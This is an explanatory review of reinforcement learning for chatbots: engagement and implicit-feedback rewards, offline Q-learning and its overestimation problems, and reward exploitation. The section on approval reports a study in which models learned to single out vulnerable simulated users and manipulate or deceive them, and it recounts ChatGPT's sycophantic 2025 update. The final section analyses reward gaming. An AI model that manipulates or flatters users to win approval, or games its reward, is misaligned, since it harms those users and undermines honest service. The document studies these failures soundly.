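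*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested 28 configurations of a chatbot, which varied how much it repeated itself, how specific its replies were, how closely they related to the person's message and how often it asked questions. Crowdworkers chatted with it for six turns, then rated it from 1 to 4 on repetition, interestingness, making sense, fluency, listening, inquisitiveness, humanness and engagingness. More than 100 people rated each configuration, and the researchers corrected for strict and lenient raters. Other crowdworkers talked to each other for comparison.

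Jaques and colleagues cite this study as evidence that less repetition and more specificity improve conversations. The first finding agrees with their 2020 results, in which the reward for avoiding repetition produced the best-rated chatbot. The second does not fit their finding that upvoted replies were no more specific. The two findings on specificity could both be right, because a person notices after six turns that everything the chatbot says is vague but may not think one vague reply is worth a downvote. A program can measure repetition and specificity from the chatbot's words, without any reaction from the person.

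### Predicting ratings from self-play

Interactive evaluation is slow and expensive, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues built an automatic substitute. It uses many of the cues that Jaques and colleagues turned into rewards. Each cue is a number $M_i$, and a linear regression finds the weights $\lambda_i$ that best predict people's ratings of quality:

$$M_H = M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i$$

To score a chatbot, the researchers first fit the weights on human conversations with all the other chatbots. The chatbot then holds 100 conversations with itself, each ten turns long, and its score is the average of $M_H$ over them. Because the number of turns is fixed, a chatbot cannot raise its score by prolonging the conversation, as it could in Li and colleagues' 2016 self-play test.

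The correlation between these scores and the chatbots' average human ratings was above 0.7. An earlier metric trained to predict human judgements had reached 0.44, but the two figures are comparable only if both describe averages over many conversations, which are much less noisy than single judgements. The correlation is also very uncertain because it comes from few chatbots. The researchers compared three designs, with and without an added component, and trained on two datasets, which makes twelve chatbots if they tested every combination. With twelve chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

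The metric also counts the messages of the chatbot's copy as if a person had written them. In self-play, the chatbot can write "haha" to itself, and if laughter has a positive weight, its score will rise. This did little harm while nobody had trained the chatbots on these cues, but a chatbot trained to maximise them could score well in self-play without being any better to talk to.

Even a high correlation between the cues and ratings across chatbots would not show that the cues make good rewards. Suppose people laugh more with fluent chatbots than with broken ones and also rate them higher, so laughter ranks the chatbots correctly. Each chatbot's funniest replies may still be its absurd mistakes, and rewarding laughter would produce more of them. Training depends on differences between replies to the same message, which comparing whole chatbots does not measure.

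### Raising the signal by training

Training a chatbot on a signal does not always raise that signal, and it did not for the 2019 chatbot rewarded for eliciting words. Even when the signal rises, people may like the chatbot less. In 2020, the chatbot with the highest human reward scored 0.25 on that measure, against −0.04 for the pretrained model, but its total rating was 11.30 against 16.03. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lower rating to repetition. They suspect that, with so little data, the trained chatbots settled on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the recordings.

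Companies with large audiences have far more data, and they have usually measured success by how much people use the chatbot. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) describes a Microsoft chatbot first released in China in 2014. By the time of the paper, it had communicated with over 660 million people. Its developers optimised it for the expected number of conversation turns per session. Sessions averaged 23 turns, which they say is higher than for other chatbots and even for conversations between people.

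An earlier overview, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), treats long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives. The longest session in China had 7,151 turns and lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one turn every 15 seconds. If one person did this, it is at least as much a reason to worry about that person as to credit the developers. The comparison with human conversations does not help much either, because people stop talking to a friend for reasons that do not apply to a chatbot, such as the friend having to leave.

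Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, offer better evidence that a company can raise engagement on purpose. They worked at Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, so the figures are the company's own. They trained a reward model on labels collected automatically from people's interactions with the chatbots, and used it to reject low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In randomized A/B tests with groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and brought back more than 30% more users.

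Random assignment makes it likely that the method caused the increase. Coming back is a stronger sign of interest than staying for another message, because the person has to decide again to talk. But both measure use, and people return to things they enjoy as well as to things they find hard to give up.

### What length and sentiment reward

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* compares several signals on the same data and examines the replies selected using each one. Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had deployed online, and 3.1 million from the people talking to it, dating from August 2022 to January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and a reply whether the signal would follow, for example whether the person would write at least 20 words. BlenderBot then generated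 20 candidate replies to each message, and the classifier picked one. BlenderBot itself was not trained with reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies. Their instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for unwanted behaviour and agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. The lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

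| Signal that picked the reply | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| The model's own probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Person replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Person writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Person writes 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
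| Positive sentiment, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Joy, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Only the leads for 20 words and for joy are significant at the 5% level. Both support the use of implicit signals, since people who took no part in the original conversations preferred the resulting replies. Some of the lead may come from choosing among 20 candidates by any sensible rule. The leads shrink to 7.5 points for 20 words and 4 points for joy when the comparison is with replies picked by the model's own probability.

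The signal closest to conversation length, whether the person replies at all, produced the most controversial replies and no improvement. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into answering once more. The 20-word signal left controversial replies at 17%, while unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5%. If each figure covers 200 replies, that is a rise from 18 to 25 unfriendly replies, which could be chance. Under the joy signal, controversial replies fell from 34 to 17, which is much less likely to be chance.

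Rewarding cheerfulness also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversial replies may keep people from discussing serious matters, such as an injustice that makes them angry. A reward for joy does not distinguish a quarrel from a conversation about something sad.

The researchers also tried to predict how many messages and words the person would send in the rest of the conversation. Their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%, so the researchers dropped these signals. This fits the finding that upvoted replies did not come from longer conversations. A single reply seems to have little predictable effect on how long a conversation lasts, at least in data like these.

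No one talked to the chatbots that used the classifiers, so the experiment shows what the signals select for, but the real effect on people's next messages is still unmeasured.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

One response to these problems is to return to explicit feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. Some of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

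Experiments with simulated users show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with real people. In an A/B test with 10,000 people, like those at Chai, that 2% would be 200 people. If the chatbot treated them badly, the average over the whole group would barely change. If they also gave more approval and stayed longer, the harm would appear in the results as a small improvement.

A milder failure reached ChatGPT users in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. The following week, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy,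 and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so we can't be sure that they caused the problem. But such a problem can get through testing when the test users judge the model in the same way as the people whose ratings trained it, as the users in OpenAI's A/B tests did. Those tests were small and had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

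### Learning from chat logs

Most work on implicit signals since 2025 studies general assistants, which people use for tasks as well as chat, so it applies only indirectly to open-domain dialogue. These assistants have a huge number of conversations but few ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1% to 3% of users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

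Text from users is much more plentiful. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations message by message and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was negative. Users rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing, and they rarely praised an answer. The feedback was harder to detect automatically, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human annotators only 55% of the time when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback.

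Liu and colleagues then trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on feedback that GPT-4o-mini had detected. The simplest method made replies that had received praise more likely and those that had received complaints less likely. With feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, stayed at 6.09, but its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved, especially with feedback from WildChat, which raised its MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 5.08.

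They also tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer using the complaint, and the small models trained on the rewritten answers. For comparison, other copies trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same requests without seeing the complaint. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers think one possible reason is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

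### Correcting for silence

Praise and complaints at least come with words. Many other implicit signals, such as copying an answer, have no negative version. A person who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it, or may have read it and been satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model this by splitting the signal in two. $Y^*$ is 1 if the person likes the answer, $T$ is 1 if they are in a situation where they would act on their opinion, and the observed signal $Y$ is the product:

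$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

Suppose people like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual replies they like. The copying rates are then 30% and 3%, so a reward model that treats every uncopied reply as bad will learn that factual answers are ten times better. But people liked 43% (0.3/0.7) of the uncopied factual answers and 59% (0.57/0.97) of the uncopied casual replies.

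Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate the probability that the person likes a reply and another to estimate the probability that they would act. For each reply without a signal, it uses both estimates to calculate how likely the person is to have liked it, as in the example, and trains on those probabilities instead of labelling every such reply "bad". Wang and colleagues tested it on three datasets with explicit ratings, hiding the ratings and simulating which replies would get a signal. Compared with treating silence as dislike, ImplicitRM raised the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model explained from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

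Wang and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because only the product of the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that they act on one they like is observable. A 30% copying rate could mean that users like 60% of responses and copy half of those, or that they like 30% and copy all of them. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the copying rate. The method also assumes that a signal always means approval, which the praise from jailbreakers in LMSYS contradicts. The simulated data satisfied this assumption by design, so the test does not show how the method would perform on real logs.

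### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues looked for signals that people give without writing or clicking anything. They collected 1,336 questions from 59 crowdworkers, who chose a topic, asked language models about it and judged the answers. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 cases, the worker compared two answers side by side.

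Reward models that had only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that also had mouse and gaze features, such as how far down the worker read and how long they spent on each answer, reached 64%. Part of that gain is doubtful, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test cases. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

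They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. The average gain was 0.12 with the text-only reward model and 0.35 with a model that used mouse data but no gaze data. Adding gaze data lowered the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' stated preferences gave a gain of 0.11, so the predicted preferences appeared to be better training data than the stated ones.

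Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which gave more weight to high-confidence predictions, while the workers' choices had no measure of confidence. The comparison therefore does not show that mouse movements reveal more than a direct answer does. The workers also knew they would have to judge the answers, so they had a reason to read carefully. Someone chatting for fun might stop reading a reply halfway through because it made them laugh.

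## Where the experience comes from: simulated partners, live users and records

Training a chatbot with rewards requires conversations to score, and researchers got these in three ways. The chatbot could talk to a copy of itself or another program playing the user, learn from people while talking to them, or learn from records of past chats. The choice affects how many new replies the chatbot can try and whether the reaction to each one comes from a person.

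### Practising with a program

In self-play training, a chatbot learns from conversations with a copy of itself. Li and colleagues trained their 2016 chatbot this way, as did Saleh and colleagues. The chatbot can try any reply and get an answer almost at once, and users never see its bad replies. Collecting conversations with people is much slower, and Jaques and colleagues needed several months to gather 14,232 pairs of message and reply.

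With REINFORCE, the chatbot has to hold new conversations before each update. The gradient formula assumes that the current policy chose the replies, and every update changes the policy.

A copy of the chatbot makes a weak partner because it has learned from the same data and has the same gaps, so it does not discourage replies that a person would find odd. It also changes whenever the chatbot does, so the two can drift away from ordinary language together. Rewards such as laughter then depend only on the chatbot and its copy.

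A separately built simulator does not drift along with the chatbot, but its usefulness depends on how well it models people. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested four systems for tasks such as booking hotels. Each held 1,000 conversations with a simulator and 400 with paid workers. The best system succeeded in 83% of its conversations with the simulator and 91% with people, and the worst in 26% and 55%. The two sets of results ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but all four systems did better with people, and the gap was larger for the worse systems. People may have rephrased their requests and worked around mistakes that defeated the simulator. The two success rates also measure slightly different things, because the workers judged for themselves whether they had reached their goal.

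Open-domain dialogue has no completed task, such as a booking, to check for success. A simulator would therefore need a model of what people enjoy, which is what the developers were trying to find out.

### Learning from people as they talk

Learning from live users gives a chatbot real reactions and lets it try new replies, as Cobot did with the residents of LambdaMOO, but it is slow. In the 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues trained each chatbot on 800 to 1,000 batches of 32 examples. If an example is one pair of message and reply, each chatbot needed at least 25,600 pairs, almost twice as many as the site had collected in several months. They trained 14 chatbots, six to compare algorithms and eight to compare rewards. Training them all live, with each pair used once, would have taken about 358,000 pairs, 25 times as many as the site had collected.

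Trying new replies on real people also exposes them to bad ones, and a chatbot that generates its own text lacks NJFun's safeguard of prewritten prompts.

Users can also teach a chatbot harmful behaviour. Jaques and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, within a day of its launch, after it started to post racist and sexual messages. Tay is good evidence that strangers will feed a chatbot abuse for fun, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because users got some of the messages by telling Tay to repeat them. A chatbot that learned live from laughter would still be vulnerable to such users, since they would laugh at the replies its developers least wanted.

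### Learning from a record

In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the chatbot cannot try new replies during training. But it learns from the reactions of real people, and developers can examine it before releasing it to the public. Training also takes little computation. In the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues trained each chatbot in about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

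Jaques and colleagues describe their study as the first to train dialogue models offline on real human interactions, which is too broad. ELVIS and NJFun had learned from recorded calls around 2000. As Jaques and colleagues mention, James Henderson, Oliver Lemon and Kallirroi Georgila combined reinforcement learning on fixed dialogue data with supervised learning in 2008, to keep the conversation close to the data. *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models* had also proposed an offline method for neural chatbots. It was aimed at customer service, where staff could score the replies but the scores would be expensive and noisy. The new element in Jaques and colleagues' work was open conversation with rewards taken from people's reactions.

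The records of ELVIS and NJFun were much better suited to learning because those systems had chosen randomly among a few options, which showed how each option turned out. A record of open conversation shows only how a person reacted to the reply the chatbot sent, not how they would have reacted to a different one.

For the same reason, developers cannot use recorded conversations alone to fully test a chatbot trained offline. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues saved each chatbot at three points in its training, chatted with all three versions and kept the one they liked best. They needed new conversations to choose which version to deploy, though not for training.

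Policy-gradient methods can learn from recorded conversations if they weight each reply by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the chatbot that wrote it. For text, these weights can quickly become very large because the ratios for individual words multiply. If the new policy makes every word of a ten-word reply 1.5 times as probable, the weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a few replies can dominate the update. Q-learning doesn't need these weights, because its target for a step does not depend on how probable the action was under the old chatbot.

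### From a chat to training steps

In the studies by Jaques and colleagues, each action is one word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Suppose a person writes "My exams are over" and the chatbot answers "great, any plans". That answer gives four training steps, one for each of its three words and one for the marker that ends it.

| State | Action | What follows | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's message | great | The state plus "great" | $r + \gamma \max Q$ over the second word |
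| … plus "great" | any | The state plus "any" | $r + \gamma \max Q$ over the third word |
| … plus "any" | plans | The state plus "plans" | $r + \gamma \max Q$ over the fourth word |
| … plus "plans" | end marker | The finished reply plus "haha sleep" | $r + \gamma \max Q$ over the first word of the next reply |

Within a reply, the next state depends on no outside input. At the end marker, the program appends the person's answer to the conversation and completes the target with the value of the best first word in the chatbot's next reply. The person's words are part of the environment's response, like the new position after a move in a game, and are never actions.

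Say the discount is 0.5, the end marker earns a reward of 1, and the best first word of the next reply has a value of 0.6. The target for the end marker is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. If "plans" earns no reward and the best fourth word has a value of 1.2, the target for "plans" is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

The maximum runs over all 20,000 words, regardless of which word the chatbot wrote next. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies these values. It moves only 0.5% of the way toward the main network at each update, which keeps the targets from changing abruptly. Both networks start from the weights of the pretrained language model. Li and colleagues had rejected this starting point in 2016, but Jaques and colleagues thought it was good because the model already gives appropriate words high scores.

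### Which words the reward reaches

Neither paper specifies whether the reward comes at the last word of a reply or at every word. They describe a reward that depends on a person's response to the finished reply, which fits the last word best. The choice makes a large difference when the discount is 0.5 per word.

If only the last word of a ten-word reply earns the reward $r$, the first word gets a credit of $0.5^9 r$, about 0.2% of it. The word before the last gets half. The opening of a reply largely determines the rest, so the words with the most influence would get the least credit. If every word earns $r$, the first word's credit adds up to

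$$r\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^9) \approx 2r$$

and the last word gets $r$ plus half the value of the next reply's opening. The opening then has plenty of credit, but a word like "great" gets the same reward in every position and has to earn its value through averages over many replies.

In both cases, the person's reaction to the chatbot's next reply has almost no effect on how the chatbot learns to begin this one, because the discount of 0.5 applies at least ten times between them. The chatbot is therefore trained on each reply nearly in isolation. Jaques and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is the only option for maximising people's feedback over the course of a conversation, but at their settings it hardly takes later replies into account. A discount of 0.99 would keep 90% of a reward ten words ahead, but it would make another problem much worse.

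### The best of 20,000 guesses

Suppose that in some state every word is really worth 0, and that the network's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is then about right, but the highest one is too high, and the Bellman target uses the highest. The chance that all $N$ estimates fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density, so the expected maximum is

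$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

With 8 actions, about the number in a simple video game, the expected maximum of independent standard normal errors is 1.4. With 20,000 actions it is 4.0, and the target would be 0.5 × 4.0 = 2 when the correct answer is 0.

The inflated target then becomes the value that the network learns for the preceding word, and it enters the target for the word before that. This use of estimates to train other estimates is called bootstrapping. If every step adds a fresh error of 4, the bias $b$ settles where $b = \gamma(b + 4)$, which gives

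$$b = \frac{4\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.5, the bias is 4. At 0.99, the value Jaques and colleagues used in their tests on simple games, it would be 396. A low discount therefore keeps the bias small, but it gives little weight to rewards more than a few words ahead.

This calculation is oversimplified, since a real network's errors are neither independent nor equal in size. Errors do harm when they are larger for some words than for others, because they can change which word comes out best, whereas an equal bias on every word would not. The errors are largest where the network has seen the least data.

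A chatbot that learns live can correct its overestimates. It tries an overrated word, gets a disappointing reaction and lowers its estimate, so overestimation can even encourage useful exploration. An offline chatbot also picks the overrated word in its calculations, but it never gets a reaction that would correct the estimate.

### Extrapolation error

Extrapolation error is the error in value estimates for actions that the record hardly contains. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term and attributes the error to three related causes. The simplest is missing data. The cleaned record from 2020 has 45,179 replies. At ten words each, that is about 450,000 word choices, nearly all in contexts that occur only once. In each of those contexts, the record contains the outcome of one word, and the network has to guess the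 values of the other 19,999 words.

Another cause is that the record is a skewed sample of what follows an action. If one person laughed at a reply that most people would ignore, the network learns to value that reply as if people usually laughed at it. Finally, training fits the network best on actions that are common in the record, which may not be the ones the new policy prefers.

Bootstrapping spreads the errors to values that the data support well. Suppose that after "great, any" the network wrongly values "zebra" at 8 and correctly values "plans" at 1. The maximum is 8, so the target for "any" is 4, discounted by half. Once the network learns this, the target for "great" is 2. Both words are in the record, but their values are now wrong because of a word that no chatbot ever used there.

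Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this is on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained at the same time for one million steps, using the same algorithm and the same stored experience. One agent controlled the robot and the other only learned from the data. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The difference between their initial policies was enough to cause this gap.

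In a further experiment, the record came from a trained expert. The offline agent failed to learn the task because its network gave high values to actions the expert had not taken, and the agent soon switched to them. An expert's record is good to imitate, but it contains few bad actions and their consequences, so Q-learning has little evidence that those actions are bad. On CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Jaques and colleagues also found that plain Q-learning failed when the record held only expert play, while simple imitation did well.

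### Taking the lowest of several estimates

One remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic. Jaques and colleagues leave dropout on in the target network, so that each pass through the network switches off a different random part of it. They run $M = 5$ passes and keep the lowest value:

$$Q(s', a') = \min_{i = 1, \dots, M} Q_T(s', a'; d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the random selection of units for pass $i$. Suppose five passes give estimates of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for a familiar word, and 4.5, 3.2, 2.6, 0.2 and −0.5 for an unfamiliar one. Both average 2.0, but the minimum is 1.9 for the familiar word and −0.5 for the unfamiliar one. The method relies on estimates varying more between passes for words that the record does not cover.

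An older technique, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of two independent networks' estimates. Jaques and colleagues rejected it because it uses more memory and computation, and because two networks that start from the same language model are not independent.

The order of the operations matters. The formula above takes the minimum across the five passes for each word, then searches for the best word. If the passes had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, this would cut the overestimate for 20,000 worthless words from 4.0 to about 1.2. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) reverses this order, combining all the actions within each pass and then taking the lowest result. With a plain maximum, that would only reduce the overestimate to about 3.7, because the best of 20,000 noisy values is high in every pass.

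In practice the gain is smaller with either order. The passes share one set of weights, so a mistake that the whole network makes appears in all five. Adding this step to plain Q-learning made no clear difference to people's ratings in either study.

### Choosing only among likely words

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the record. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a model on the record to generate such actions. The agent draws several actions from this model, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. They prove that in a finite problem with no randomness, a tabular form of the method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, from any state in the record. The idea of restricting actions carries over to conversation, but the proof does not, because people's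 reactions are far from deterministic.

Jaques and colleagues adapted it to words. A pretrained language model already gives a probability $p(a \mid s)$ for every next word, and it has learned from far more text than the record contains, so they used it instead of training a new model. Nor did they need the small adjustments, which make sense for the torque of a motor but not for a word. The policy is

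$$\pi(s) = \underset{a_i \sim p(a \mid s)}{\arg\max}\; Q(s, a_i)$$

The method samples several candidate words from the language model and takes the one with the highest estimated value. When every word has a true value of zero and the value estimates have unit errors, using ten candidates reduces the overestimate from 4.0 to 1.5.

Sampling candidate words can still let unsuitable ones through. Suppose thousands of unsuitable words share 5% of the probability at each position. Ten samples then include at least one of them 40% of the time, and the chance of never drawing one over a ten-word reply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The policy picks an unsuitable candidate whenever the Q-network wrongly rates it highest, whereas ordinary sampling would choose an unsuitable word only 5% of the time.

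The chatbots trained with this method wrote varied, nearly random text. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the Q-network. Its training doesn't keep it close to the language model, so it drifts away and its values for ordinary language become unrealistic. The researchers add that leaving out the adjustment step may have hurt the method.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues called this adaptation naïve, although Jaques and colleagues had thanked Fujimoto for approving it. Their own discrete version drops the sampling and allows an action only if its probability $G(a \mid s)$ is a large enough fraction of the most probable action's:

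$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau$$

If the top word has a probability of 0.4 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.3, only words with a probability above 0.12 qualify, which excludes the thousands of rare words. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold near 1 gives imitation.

They tested it on Atari video games, with 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained player. Ordinary Q-learning and the existing offline methods did worse than the player that produced the data. Those methods included the KL control that Jaques and colleagues had found to be better than batch-constrained Q-learning. The threshold version matched or beat the player with its random moves removed.

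This result casts doubt on the comparison in the dialogue studies, because they used a weak implementation of the rival method. It does not settle which method is better for chat. An Atari game has at most tens of actions, and KL control's reference model had to be learned from the same record. In dialogue, the reference is a language model trained on much more text. The threshold version still needs to be tested on conversations with people.

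### Later offline methods

Another way to avoid overrated words is never to ask the network about them. *Implicit Q-learning* trains one network to estimate the value $Q$ of recorded actions and another to estimate a value $V$ for each state, which replaces the maximum in the Bellman target. The second network does not average the recorded values but leans toward the high ones, by minimising

$$\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q < V)\right| \, (Q - V)^2$$

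with $\tau$ between 0.5 and 1. If four recorded replies to similar messages have values of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25. At $\tau = 0.9$, the minimum lies where 0.9 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × 3V, so V is 0.75. The estimate moves toward the best recorded outcome and cannot go above it, whatever the network would have guessed for unrecorded replies.

*Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) brought this to language models. When generating text, it raises the probability of words whose $Q$ is above the state's value and lowers that of the others. Its code covers the word-guessing game Wordle, question-and-answer dialogues about images, and Reddit comments. None of these is a live conversation, so they don't show whether the method would do better with people than the one from Jaques and colleagues.

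In 2022, Siddharth Verma and colleagues used fine-tuned language models to train an offline critic for dialogue in a system called CHAI. Lubis and colleagues object that CHAI was tested on only a very small set of states and actions.

Lubis and colleagues kept the dropout minimum and had the policy choose a code for each reply, close to the codes of recorded replies, so that it had no reason to pick odd single words. Offline training raised their system's average success rate with the simulator from 32% to 39% over five runs. They then used the same kind of critic to evaluate systems. Trained only on recorded conversations, the critic estimates how well conversations would end if a given system took over. They compared its estimates with the usual score for recorded conversations, which inserts a system's replies between the recorded user's messages and counts successes.

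| System | Usual score on the record | Critic's estimate | Success with simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT, built on GPT-2 | 67.2% | 52.5 | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| LAVA, trained offline | 73.4% | 51.8 | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| LAVA, rewarded with the usual score | 94.8% | 49.0 | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| HDSA, trained without reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 49.0 | 25.9% | 55.3% |

The usual score is misleading here, since its correlation with success among people is −0.46. The recorded user was answering someone else, so a system can mention an address at the wrong moment and still get credit, while the "user" carries on as if nothing had happened. The correlation is 0.76 for the critic and 0.99 for the simulator. With only four systems, however, the 95% interval for 0.76 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, so the critic's advantage is not established. The critic's estimates also lie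 within four points of one another, although success with people ranged from 55% to 91%. The offline version of LAVA did no better with people than the version trained on the usual score.

Much recent work on chat logs, including that of Liu and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, avoids Q-learning. Pang and colleagues pick among sampled replies in a way that resembles batch-constrained Q-learning with whole replies as candidates. A whole reply sampled from a good model is rarely as odd as a single word can be. Neither approach bootstraps, so a wrong estimate for one reply does not spread to the others. The drawback is that both judge a reply mainly by the reaction right after it.

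## How rewards are exploited and replies degenerate

Reinforcement learning can make a chatbot's replies worse, and a bad reply can have several causes. It may be dull because likelihood training had already made dull replies probable. It may come from reward exploitation, in which the chatbot raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to represent. It may come from language drift, the loss of normal, understandable language during reinforcement learning. Or the network may have overestimated the reply's value, leading the chatbot to choose a reply that earns little reward.

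| Failure | Cause | How to recognise it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited dullness | Likelihood training and decoding favour replies that fit any message | The pretrained model gives the same dull replies | Different data, loss or decoding |
| Reward exploitation | The reward is high for some bad replies | Measured reward rises while people's ratings fall | A corrected reward, or a limit on how far the policy can move |
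| Language drift | The reward doesn't depend on whether the language is normal | Replies become less and less probable under the pretrained model | Continued training on human text, or a penalty for departing from it |
| Wrong value estimates | The network guesses the value of words that the record hardly contains | Replies earn much less than the network predicted | Trying those words on people, or a policy that avoids them |

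Exploitation and drift are the hardest causes of degenerate replies to tell apart. One test is to rewrite the reply in ordinary English and recompute its reward. If the reward falls, the fault was earning reward. If it stays the same, the reward doesn't depend on the fault, which suggests drift or wrong value estimates. Wrong estimates are mainly a problem in Q-learning, because REINFORCE learns from the rewards that replies received.

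### The chatbot that asked questions

Jaques and colleagues published a conversation with a chatbot that had learned from recorded chats by plain Q-learning, with no penalty for departing from the pretrained model. A person greets it with "hey, what's up?" and it answers "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The reply continues with "how do you work for you" and stops mid-phrase, apparently at the limit of 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The next reply contains "where did you say to me?" When the person thanks the chatbot, its response begins with the same words as its first reply.

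They explain that the chatbot was exploiting its reward by asking a question every turn and using the maximum number of tokens. Jaques and colleagues printed the first two exchanges again in 2020 with the same explanation in the caption, but their main text uses "where did you say to me?" as an example of a model that overvalues language missing from its data. A better reward would stop the exploitation, and more data would correct the value estimates, but neither remedy would fix the other problem.

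The questions themselves exploited the question reward, because the chatbot collected it in full every turn, whatever the person answered. But a single short question was enough for that, so the second question mark in "get??" and the further questions in the same reply did not increase it.

The reward doesn't explain the length of the replies either. The total reward had no term for the number of words the chatbot writes, in 2019 or 2020. If the reward comes at the end of a reply, the discount of 0.5 per token makes a long reply a poor choice. At the first token, the discount reduces the reward for a three-token reply to a quarter of its value, and the reward for a 30-token reply to about two billionths. If every token earns the reward, tokens in the next reply would earn it at the same rate, so one long reply has little advantage over several short ones.

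Errors in the value estimates are a better explanation for the length. The chatbot ends a reply only when the end marker has the highest estimated value of all 20,000 words. If the estimates were pure noise, this would happen at one position in 20,000 on average, and more than 99.8% of replies would run to the limit. Real estimates are better than noise, but a reply will keep going if, at each position, the chatbot overestimates just one word enough to rank it above the end marker.

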